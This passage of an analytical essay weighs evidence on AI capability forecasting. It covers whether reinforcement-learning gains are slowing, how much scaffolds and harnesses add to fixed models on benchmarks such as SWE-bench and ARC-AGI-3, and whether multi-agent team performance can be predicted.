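Others reached a similar conclusion in different ways. Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly, so progress from extra training would slow and future gains would depend more on expensive inference. In early 2026, another forecaster noted that METR's time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven. His best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and return fully to the seven-month rate in 2027. Two years at the faster rate would still leave models two years ahead of the old trend, with time horizons about ten times longer than it would have given.

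The index shows no clear slowdown so far. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 17.5 points in the year to June 2025 and by 15.0 in the year to June 2026. The first figure includes the initial jump, when o1-mini beat the old trend by 4.7 points. Without that jump, the first figure would be 12.8, so the underlying pace may have picked up slightly.

The compute limit might not have arrived yet, but some evidence suggests that xAI had reached it by July 2025. A slide at the launch of Grok 4 that month implied that the company had spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Epoch AI thinks the true share was between 10 percent (its estimate for o3) and 100 percent of pre-training compute. If other leading developers did the same, You was roughly right about compute, but the slowdown he considered likely to follow hasn't appeared in the index.

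For a while in the summer of 2026, progress seemed to be falling behind the trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a score of 162.5, and by 1 September no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it. The trend line had reached 165 by then, so the best model was about two months behind.

Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The website Globaia lists it at 174 on the index, compared with 168.0 on Epoch AI's trend line for 12 November. If that score is accurate, the model was about five months ahead of trend and just inside the 90 percent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1.

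The comparison is unreliable because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. GPT-4 scores 122 on Globaia's chart, down from 126 in the September data, so the new calculation may have stretched the scale at both ends. Other tests suggest a real improvement. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a programming benchmark, up from 56.3 percent for Fable 5.1. However, Fable 5.2 came second to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business tasks.

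A single model isn't enough to show that the pace has increased again, and strong results in November don't prove that reinforcement learning can still produce large gains. Better data, better tools or longer inference could have replaced it as the main source of progress, and the index doesn't separate their effects. The prediction that the pace will fully return to the seven-month rate in 2027 is also unresolved.

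## How much does a scaffold add to a fixed model, and for how long?

Reasoning models came from a new kind of training, so users had to wait for developers to release them. A scaffold needs no training. Anyone with access to a model can write a new scaffold for it, so a model already in public use could in principle improve overnight. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 found an uncertain gain of eight points. In 2026 several groups held a newer model fixed and changed only the software around it, and their results ranged from no measurable gain to about 80 points. Much of that variation depends on what the plain version of the agent lacked.

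### The first layer and the layers after it

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning contests with human leaderboards. In the barest setup, the model read a description of the data and wrote a complete program as text. The harness ran the program and, if it crashed, sent back the error message. In the next setup, the model could open files, run code and fix its own mistakes within one session. Both setups had six hours and the same graphics chip.

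Letting models run code made by far the largest difference in the study. Strong open models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly, and the weaker Gemma 4 also improved.

The researchers then added the kinds of features that published harnesses use. They gave GLM 5.2 a full day to make a series of attempts and tested four rules for choosing which earlier attempt to build on, such as always taking the latest or always taking the best. The choice of rule made little difference, and the widest gap between two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard (95 percent interval −1.4 to 6.6). A single day-long session, with a short prompt to continue whenever the model stopped, won medals more often than any of the four rules.

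Extra agents didn't help either. On a smaller set of 14 tasks, the single session won medals 56 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when it had helpers to delegate to and 33 percent for three parallel agents that could message one another. Four published harnesses, run as their developers released them, also failed to beat the single session with any of the strong models. One of them, MLEvolve, did better on average with the small Gemma 4 31B, though the intervals for medals overlapped.

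These tests could easily have missed a modest gain. The 95 percent interval for the single session on those 14 tasks runs from 48 to 63 percent, so the tests would probably not have detected a five-point gain from an extra layer.

Commercial coding products are a harder test of the same idea, because their developers have put far more work into them. People often suspect that METR's time horizons are too low, since METR runs models in its own general scaffolds instead of Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their models. METR (2026) tested this in February 2026 by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a plain act-and-observe loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate them.

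METR randomly resampled its data many times and counted how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a model related to GPT-5 that might use Codex much better. METR doubted that switching to it would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would equal four months of progress at the recent rate. The tasks also suit METR's scaffolds better than products like Codex, which mostly serve people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do something more, although the tests had no user to respond.

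### Thirty-five updates to one harness

If the extra layers add so little, a harness shouldn't improve much with further development. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open coding harness. They ran every release with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, and some early releases did better than later ones. Later releases also used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

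Fifty tasks can't show much, though. If a release fixes about half of them, the standard error of its score is up to

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7 points

On a simple test, two releases would have to differ by about 20 points to rule out chance. A trend line through all 35 releases is more sensitive. By the same arithmetic, a steady rise of 8 points from the first release to the last would just reach significance, and the study would detect a rise of 11 points about four times in five. Running everything twice would lower these thresholds by about 30 percent. The result is therefore good evidence against a large, steady improvement, but the study could have missed a five-point gain from the harness.

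Some of the updates may have cancelled each other out. Releases with more new features tended to fix more bugs, with a correlation of 0.44. Changes to how the harness managed the model's context, or passed text to and from the model, were most often associated with worse results. The project's automatic checks caught none of the concrete examples of decline that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented, because the checks test whether the code runs. Nobody was testing whether the agent still fixed bugs as well as before.

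### When the plain version gets stuck

One of the biggest gains in these experiments came from changing how the model submitted its fixes. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw to a benchmark of 350 software bugs. With a bare connection, the model, GLM 5.1, had to write each fix as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to change in a strict format, and it solved 19.3 percent of the tasks. When it could edit the files directly and the benchmark produced the patch, it solved 71.2 percent.

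The benchmark could not apply 69 percent of the patches from the bare connection. Of the rest, about 62 percent were correct, compared with 72 percent for the full connection. GLM 5.1 could evidently already fix most of these bugs before anyone improved the scaffold.

Differences between finished harnesses were smaller. Across seven of them, the gap between the best and worst scores was 10 points for GLM 5.1, 10 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 24 for Qwen 3.6-flash, the model with the lowest scores. A cheap harness called GenericAgent came last with all three models. Without it and a modified version of it, the gaps fall to 4, 6 and 10 points. So a poor harness can lower scores a lot, but the choice among reasonable ones matters much less.

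A capable model can also fail because it runs out of room in its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, including everything it has done so far on a task. In the booking website example, a few long files and a failed test log might fill a small window before the model has changed any code.

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two settings of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the open model Qwen3.6. The first setting kept the whole history in the context window and stopped when the window was full. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled, told the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command, and guarded against a few common command errors. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the second setting solved 72 tasks, compared with 43 for the first.

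The advantage shrank as the window grew. At 43,008 tokens the two settings solved 76 and 87 tasks, and at 262,144 tokens they solved 102 and 101. Million-token windows are now affordable, so this gain matters mostly for small models on cheap hardware and for very long jobs. Each task ran only once per setting, and Lewis had developed the settings partly on tasks from the same benchmarks. The effect at the smallest window is too large for either problem to explain easily.

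The size of the gain is harder to interpret when the scaffolds also have different tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on questions that call for browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points when he excluded runs hit by a software fault, and by 14 when he counted them as failures. The worst was a plain ReAct loop with a web browser tool, while the two scaffolds with separate planning steps had web search and a text editor.

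Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to save money. A separate planning step may have replaced some of the thinking that Opus would normally have done itself. If so, the gap would be smaller in ordinary use.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, did so badly that OpenAI's staff reviewed its attempts to find out why.

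OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's low scores to the benchmark's official harness, which it says discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model's reasoning was kept and a long history was summarised instead of cut off (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

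ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, on a set of games that it doesn't publish. Its Standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

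| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

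The two famous scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different levels of effort. The harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra in the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning switched off, beat its best Standard score by 34 points.

The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level, so more inference can't explain this gain. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished more than three times as fast. This is one of the clearest cases of a gain at fixed training compute that needs no extra inference compute.

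It is less clear that the gain was new. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and already uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The Standard harness therefore differed from the conditions Astra was trained in, and much of the 37-point difference comes from that harness lowering the score, which the Provider Adapter avoids. A forecaster who saw only the jump from 62.7 to 99.9 might credit a new scaffold, although customers had already been using much the same arrangement.

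ARC Prize concluded that the two harnesses serve different purposes, and it will publish both scores from now on. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with this harness. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

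Mixing the two harnesses also exaggerates the difference between models. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a rise of 55 points in one model generation.

A smaller experiment on the same benchmark had no such mismatch. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) changed one instruction in an agent built on Codex to tell the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then resumed the conversation and reminded the agent of its goal. The average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Scores on a set of mazes mostly rose too, but scores on practical command-line tasks hardly changed.

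An agent designed around ARC-AGI-3 did better still, although it had no extra information about the rules of the games. Rodionov traced part of its lead to restarting. The general agent had instructions on when to restart a game but apparently didn't use them reliably. Letting a script handle the restarts closed between 34 and 60 percent of the gap.

### Paying for a better score

Rodionov's improved agent also used more tokens, and he couldn't tell how much of its gain came from the extra inference. The same uncertainty applies to several of the other results.

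Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that changing the scaffold mostly changed the cost. They ran three open models on 642 software tasks in three scaffolds: mini-swe-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool, and Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing. GLM-5.3's scores were within 1 point of each other across the three scaffolds and Kimi K3's were within 2, but Inkling scored 84.1 percent in Pi and 91.6 percent in OpenCode.

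Scores this close to 100 leave little room for a scaffold to help, but the pattern was similar on the 51 hardest tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them with every scaffold, while Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved between 21 and 32, depending on the scaffold. Dan and colleagues calculated that the scaffold explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, but the choice of model explained only 2.7 percent, because most of the variation came from the tasks and from chance.

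Comparing scores with costs shows how differently these gains come about:

| Comparison | Score | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis: small window, plain history to shortened history | 25% to 43% | 2.1 times the tokens |
| Zheng and colleagues: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent to Hermes Agent | 71.5% to 81.7% | 3 times the cost |
| Dan and colleagues: Kimi K3, Pi to mini-swe-agent | 96.0% to 97.5%, not significant | 2 times the tokens per solved task |
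| ARC Prize: Astra, best Standard run to best Provider Adapter run | 62.7% to 99.9% | 28% lower cost |

In the small-window experiment, the improved version used more tokens partly because it could keep working, while the plain version often ran out of space and stopped. A fairer test would keep restarting the plain version with an empty window until it had used as many tokens. Some of the improved version's 29 extra solutions would probably disappear, but nobody has run that comparison.

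GenericAgent might also catch up with Hermes Agent if it could try each task three times and keep a fix that passed its own tests. But the ranking doesn't depend on spending alone. With the same model, the ZeroClaw harness cost $99, nearly three times as much as Hermes Agent, and scored almost six points lower.

### Does later training absorb the scaffold?

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training now does what their extra layers used to do. Early harnesses controlled when a model drafted, when it debugged and which attempt it built on. Developers have since trained models on long sessions with tools, and the records of the single-session agent show it doing much of this unprompted. It tried unusual techniques, refined the ones that scored well and reused its earlier work. On this view, a scaffold's advantage lasts until a developer trains the next model to do the same thing.

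The best historical example is chain of thought, which began as a prompting technique and was later trained into models. Some of the 2026 results fit the same pattern. Gemma 4 31B was the only model that did better with a published harness than in the single session, and Inkling was more sensitive to its scaffold than two stronger models were. In the comparison of seven harnesses, nanobot trailed the best harness by 10 points with the weakest model but by only 2 with the strongest.

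In other tests, stronger models did not always depend less on their scaffold. Starace had predicted that they would, and on the easier questions this looked roughly right, with a gap between scaffolds of 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 13 or less for the three leading models. But on the harder questions, after he excluded the faulty runs, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than either of the smaller Claude models. The agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 also kept its lead when Rodionov switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

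On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the stronger model gained more. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for the stronger Astra, although the two tests used different games. Training can teach a model either to work without a scaffold or to rely on one. According to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, Qwen and Claude models have also had some training with particular harnesses.

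Separating habits from access narrows the disagreement. Planning, checking work and abandoning a failed approach are habits, and a developer can reward a model for them during training. But training can't give a model access to the shop's files, the web or text that the harness has deleted. Gains from access should last until the ordinary version of the product offers the same access. The scaffold then has no advantage over that version, though the model itself may be no better than before.

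Even for habits, the evidence is indirect. Most of these studies compare models of different strength at about the same time, and weak models differ from strong ones in many ways besides their training with tools. A gap can also close because the test has become too easy. A better experiment would run the same scaffold and the same plain loop on each new model from one developer, with equal token budgets and tasks that leave room for improvement. If the gap kept shrinking, absorption would be the likely cause.

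### Predicting the size and the lifespan

The size of a gain is easiest to predict when something specific is blocking the model. We can count how often that happens and assume that, once someone removes the obstacle, those runs will succeed as often as the rest:

expected gain = share of runs blocked × success rate of the other runs

For the bare connection to OpenClaw, the predicted gain is 0.69 × 0.62, or about 43 points. The actual gain was 52 points. Anyone who had read the failed runs could have made this forecast before the new connection existed, without knowing how much compute went into GLM 5.1.

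Testing a model without the obstacle can also show the most a scaffold is likely to add. Qwen3.6 solved 43 tasks with the small context window and 102 with the large one, so a scaffold that only saved space was unlikely to add more than 59. The scaffold Lewis tested added 29, about half of that.

OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar warning about Astra five weeks before ARC Prize published its scores. Adding the same 25 points to Astra's 62.7 would have given a forecast of about 88 percent, and multiplying by the same factor would have given 100 percent. Both forecasts were right about the direction, and the second was very close, but nobody could have known in advance which calculation to use.

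This approach doesn't work for a habit that nobody has thought of teaching. The failed runs show that the agent gave up too early or kept repeating itself, but not how many of those runs would succeed with a new instruction. It is just as hard to predict when someone will discover the problem. OpenAI found the one with the ARC-AGI-3 harness because a low score puzzled its staff enough to investigate.

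How long a scaffold's gain lasts affects the trend afterwards. Suppose a plain agent scores 40 on some test, and next year's model will score 52 in the same plain setup. A new scaffold now adds 10 points, equal to ten months of progress at that rate, and raises the best score to 50. If next year's model gains nothing from the scaffold because its developer has trained it to do what the scaffold did, the best score rises by only 2 points, to 52. If half of the scaffold's gain survives, the best score reaches 57, and if all of the gain survives, it reaches 62. In the first case, a forecast that ignored scaffolds would be 10 points too low this year but correct next year.

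Past model scores rose partly because developers trained models to do what earlier scaffolds had done for them. A forecast that extends the trend in those scores and then adds a separate yearly gain for scaffolds, such as the tenfold rate that Lifland and colleagues estimated, would therefore count the same ideas twice.

Absorption also doesn't affect a model that has already been released. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't replace their copies, and any scaffold that works on it will keep working. The settings Lewis fixed for Qwen3.6 also helped three other open models without retuning, and one of them, Devstral, went from solving 22 tasks to 53. For judging the risks of an open release, the useful estimate is how much all future scaffolds might add to that model, even if the next generation will need none of them.

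## Can the effect of organising many agents be predicted?

A scaffold can also have many agents work on one task. Helper agents did not improve GLM 5.2's results in the machine learning contests, but some researchers expect far more from large groups. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. They argue that it may first appear as a network of agents. No single agent would be generally intelligent, but each would make up for what the others lack. They call this a patchwork AGI and think it could emerge suddenly.

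### A patchwork of ordinary agents

In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first hands out the work, the second searches for news and company filings, the third pulls the revenue figures out of the documents, and the fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

That is partly because each agent has only some of the tools. One agent with all of them might manage alone, so the example doesn't show that a group is better. Tomašev and colleagues also give reasons a group might do better that don't depend on splitting up the tools. Each agent has its own context window, so the group can take in more text than any one member. Cheap specialists may be better value than a leading model for most tasks, and shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use one another.

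The paper describes several possible speeds. The network's skills could build up slowly as more agents join, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the component that splits up tasks and decides which agent does what. The change could also be so continuous that nobody could say when it happened. These possibilities cover nearly every outcome, and the paper gives no date or size for the change. Forecasters can still use the proposed cause of a jump. A new orchestrator, like any other scaffold, could spread quickly through existing agents.

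### Two hundred and sixty configurations

To predict what a new orchestrator would add, we need to know what organisation adds to agents that are otherwise the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
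- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks what they return.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

They ran these on six benchmarks, but Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two, which left 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget.

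| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
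| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |

In the best case, the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. In the worst, it fell from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. The average effect across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3 percent.

The records of the runs help explain the two extremes. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. But the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. On the finance questions, one agent could study the news while another read filings and a third looked at the company's operations,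 and none had to wait for the others.

The budget was tiny, though. An attempt used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning on average, while METR's agents could use 500,000 per task in 2024. Messages take up much more of a small budget. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns a team takes grows with the number of agents, n, roughly as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent. A shared budget of 4,800 tokens would give them about 31 tokens per turn, barely enough for a sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of more than three or four agents run into a hard limit, but the limit depends on the token budget. With a hundred times as many tokens, ten agents would have about 3,000 per turn.

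### Right about the team, wrong about the score

Kim and colleagues then looked for an equation that would predict the success rate of any configuration. The equation uses the model's score on an intelligence index, the number of tools and agents, and the single agent's success rate on the task. It also includes measures of coordination, such as how many extra turns the team takes, how often its members exchange messages and how much of their work overlaps. Further terms account for interactions between these factors, bringing the total to 20 parameters.

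They fitted the equation to four-fifths of the configurations, predicted the rest, and repeated this until they had held out each configuration once. The result was an R² of 0.373. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average success rate. At 0.373, the typical error is only about 21 percent smaller than with that guess:

1 − √(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.21

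With a different measure of the models' ability, taken from their own results as single agents, R² rose to 0.413.

An equation with only the intelligence index, the number of tools and the number of agents achieved most of this accuracy, reaching 0.360. The other 16 parameters added 0.013, and the full equation was the worst of the four versions tested on AIC, a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. The coordination measures may have added so little because Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement one fixed set of values for all six benchmarks. The measures therefore provided little information beyond which of the five arrangements a configuration used.

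Yet the equation identified the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. An equation can predict scores badly and still pick the best arrangement. If it predicts 50 percent for a single agent and 60 for a team, and the real scores are 30 and 40, both predictions are 20 points too high, but it still correctly favours the team.

The 87 percent applies to familiar benchmarks, because the equation had already been fitted to other configurations on the same tasks. It did not hold for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three, the equation ranked the hybrid team first and predicted a success rate of 56 percent. The hybrid teams scored between 39 and 44 percent, and a centralised or decentralised team did better every time. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored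 39 percent, while a single agent scored 45 percent.

So a forecaster can use it to choose among known arrangements for a familiar kind of task, but should still run a small test. It can't predict what a new orchestrator would achieve, because the forecaster must first run the new arrangement to get the coordination measures. Tomašev and colleagues expect a jump in exactly this case.

### The 45 percent rule

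The best-known finding from this work is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. It comes from two terms in the equation. If b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, then

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × b

The effect reaches zero when b is about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a single-agent score of roughly 45 percent. Above that, there is too little room for improvement to make up for the overhead of coordinating several agents.

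I would treat the exact threshold with suspicion. The 95 percent interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, enough to move the threshold a long way in either direction. The 0.236 is also uncertain, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for having only six benchmarks or, separately, for testing 19 coefficients at once. One result remains significant after both corrections, and Kim and colleagues present it as confirmation of the threshold. But it shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where single agents already do well, not whether a team would help.

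The benchmark averages fit the rule loosely. Workbench is an exception, because the decentralised team made a small gain even though single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time, which is above the threshold. Below the threshold, the best team's gain ranged from 2 to 81 percent, so the rule is of little use for predicting the size of a gain.

The individual models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench fit the 45 percent threshold better. The best team beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45 percent, but in only one of the seven where it scored 45 or higher. Chance accounts for some of this pattern, because each score came from 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 points. An unlucky single agent is more likely to score below the threshold, and its low score is also easier to beat. But some of the gaps are large (GPT-5 nano went from 5 percent alone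 to 35 percent with the best team on SWE-bench Verified), and weak models probably have more to gain.

### Is there a scaling law for teams?

An earlier paper promised something much closer to the scaling laws for training. Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, connected GPT-3.5 agents in networks of 1 to 64 nodes. An agent at each node produced or revised a piece of work, and another agent on each connection criticised it. In the densest network, 64 nodes meant more than a thousand agents. Average quality across four benchmarks roughly followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

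quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β × (log n − α))) + δ

Here n is the number of nodes, α sets where the curve is steepest, β sets how steep it is, γ sets how much quality can rise, and δ sets the quality it rises from. If these constants were the same everywhere, a forecaster could test a few small teams and predict how large a team must be before its quality suddenly improves.

But Qian and colleagues fitted all four constants separately for each type of network, using only seven network sizes. A curve that flexible can fit almost any smooth rise. It is also little help in predicting the rise beforehand, because results from the flat early part barely constrain how high the curve will go. Some of the rise may reflect length rather than quality. The work became 7.5 times as long between 1 and 16 nodes, and longer work tends to score better on some measures.

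Later tests found less regular patterns. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, added identical agents one after another and found diminishing returns, with larger teams sometimes doing worse. They attribute this to coordination overhead rather than the growing amount of text. In Kim and colleagues' own test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents can cause a complete breakdown in models that cooperate poorly, because each agent then has many more possible actions to consider.

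Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. A textbook formula gives the number of truly independent opinions among N agents whose errors have a correlation of r:

independent opinions = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If r is 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of agents could be worth more than 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a related law with two constants, which a developer can estimate from a small pilot. One of them indicates whether a team has a fixed limit like this or keeps gaining from extra agents. This approach seems more promising to me than a universal curve because the developer first measures the team in question. But the law counts independent answers, so it suits questions that several agents attempt in parallel better than projects in which they divide the work.

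Researchers don't agree on what to count. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) predicts the best possible performance of a group of models from their total number of parameters, not the number of agents. If that is right, a forecast for a group depends on the size of its models, and so partly on the compute used to train them. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) find an optimum of about eight agents for building web applications, but this is the team size that minimises tokens per agent. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, and the optimum doesn't show which team built the best application.

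### Teamwork or more tokens?

The most impressive early result came from a commercial product, described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans a search and sends several other agents to look for information in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the others, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, the system split up the list and found them, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

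But the team also used far more inference compute. A single Anthropic agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95 percent. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

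Anthropic measured the team's advantage on a different test from the one that produced the 80 percent figure, so we can't conclude that tokens produced 80 percent of that advantage. We would have to give the single agent the same token budget to find out how much they contributed. Kim and colleagues did match budgets, and their best team gained only 9 percent on web research. Their tasks and models were different and their budgets much smaller, but the contrast suggests that extra tokens account for a lot of Anthropic's gain.

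A team can still be useful if one agent cannot make good use of those tokens. In 2025, a single agent could fill its context window or stop long before it had used four times the budget. Agents have since become better at long sessions, which should reduce the team's advantage.

Anthropic's account also shows how much the system's performance depended on its prompts. Early versions sometimes launched 50 agents for a simple question. In one case, two agents duplicated each other's work on current supply chains while a third researched the car industry's 2021 chip shortage. Anthropic fixed much of this by writing rules for how to delegate and how many agents to use for each question. A forecaster who had tested only the first version would have underestimated the product.

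### Agents that learn to work together

All the teams so far consisted of models that developers had trained mostly to work alone. Developers could instead reward a whole team for its results, much as they rewarded models for reasoning well. But it is hard to work out which agents deserve the credit, because if nine agents produce one correct answer, several may have contributed nothing.

According to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI avoided the problem in its Kimi K2.5 model by training only the orchestrator and leaving the other agents unchanged. Zarov, Course and colleagues ignored the problem and trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all using the same parameters. The agents shared files and a message board, worked to a deadline, and received the same reward for the team's result.

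The trained model, Avalon-M1, scored higher as a team of up to nine than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, its score rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent. Zarov and colleagues also ran two other models in the same harness, and each did worse as a team on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, started from the same base model as Avalon-M1, so the difference between those two must come from later training. Someone who had tested the harness only on Nemotron would have predicted that working as a team lowers scores.

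Tests of untrained teams therefore poorly predict how much a trained team will gain, and can even indicate a loss instead of a gain, or the reverse. They do seem to show which tasks suit teams. Avalon-M1 gained most on knowledge work that agents could divide up and nothing on coding, a pattern similar to Kim and colleagues' results for finance and SWE-bench Verified. Training can teach agents not to duplicate one another's work, but some steps must still be finished before the next can start.

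Most of Avalon-M1's advantage also came from extra tokens. When Zarov and colleagues gave the single agent as many output tokens as the team, it recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Eight agents working separately, with a final step to choose the best answer, did about as well as the team. The main benefit of teamwork was speed, which could matter as much as a higher score for a job with a deadline. The researchers estimate that the team reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents.

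The team's organisation also changed during training. On software projects, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent, and the share of all attempts that included a review of another agent's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. Even a team of nine in Avalon-M1 developed some layers of management, although Tomašev and colleagues had suggested that AI groups would have less need for them because one coordinator could talk to every agent directly.

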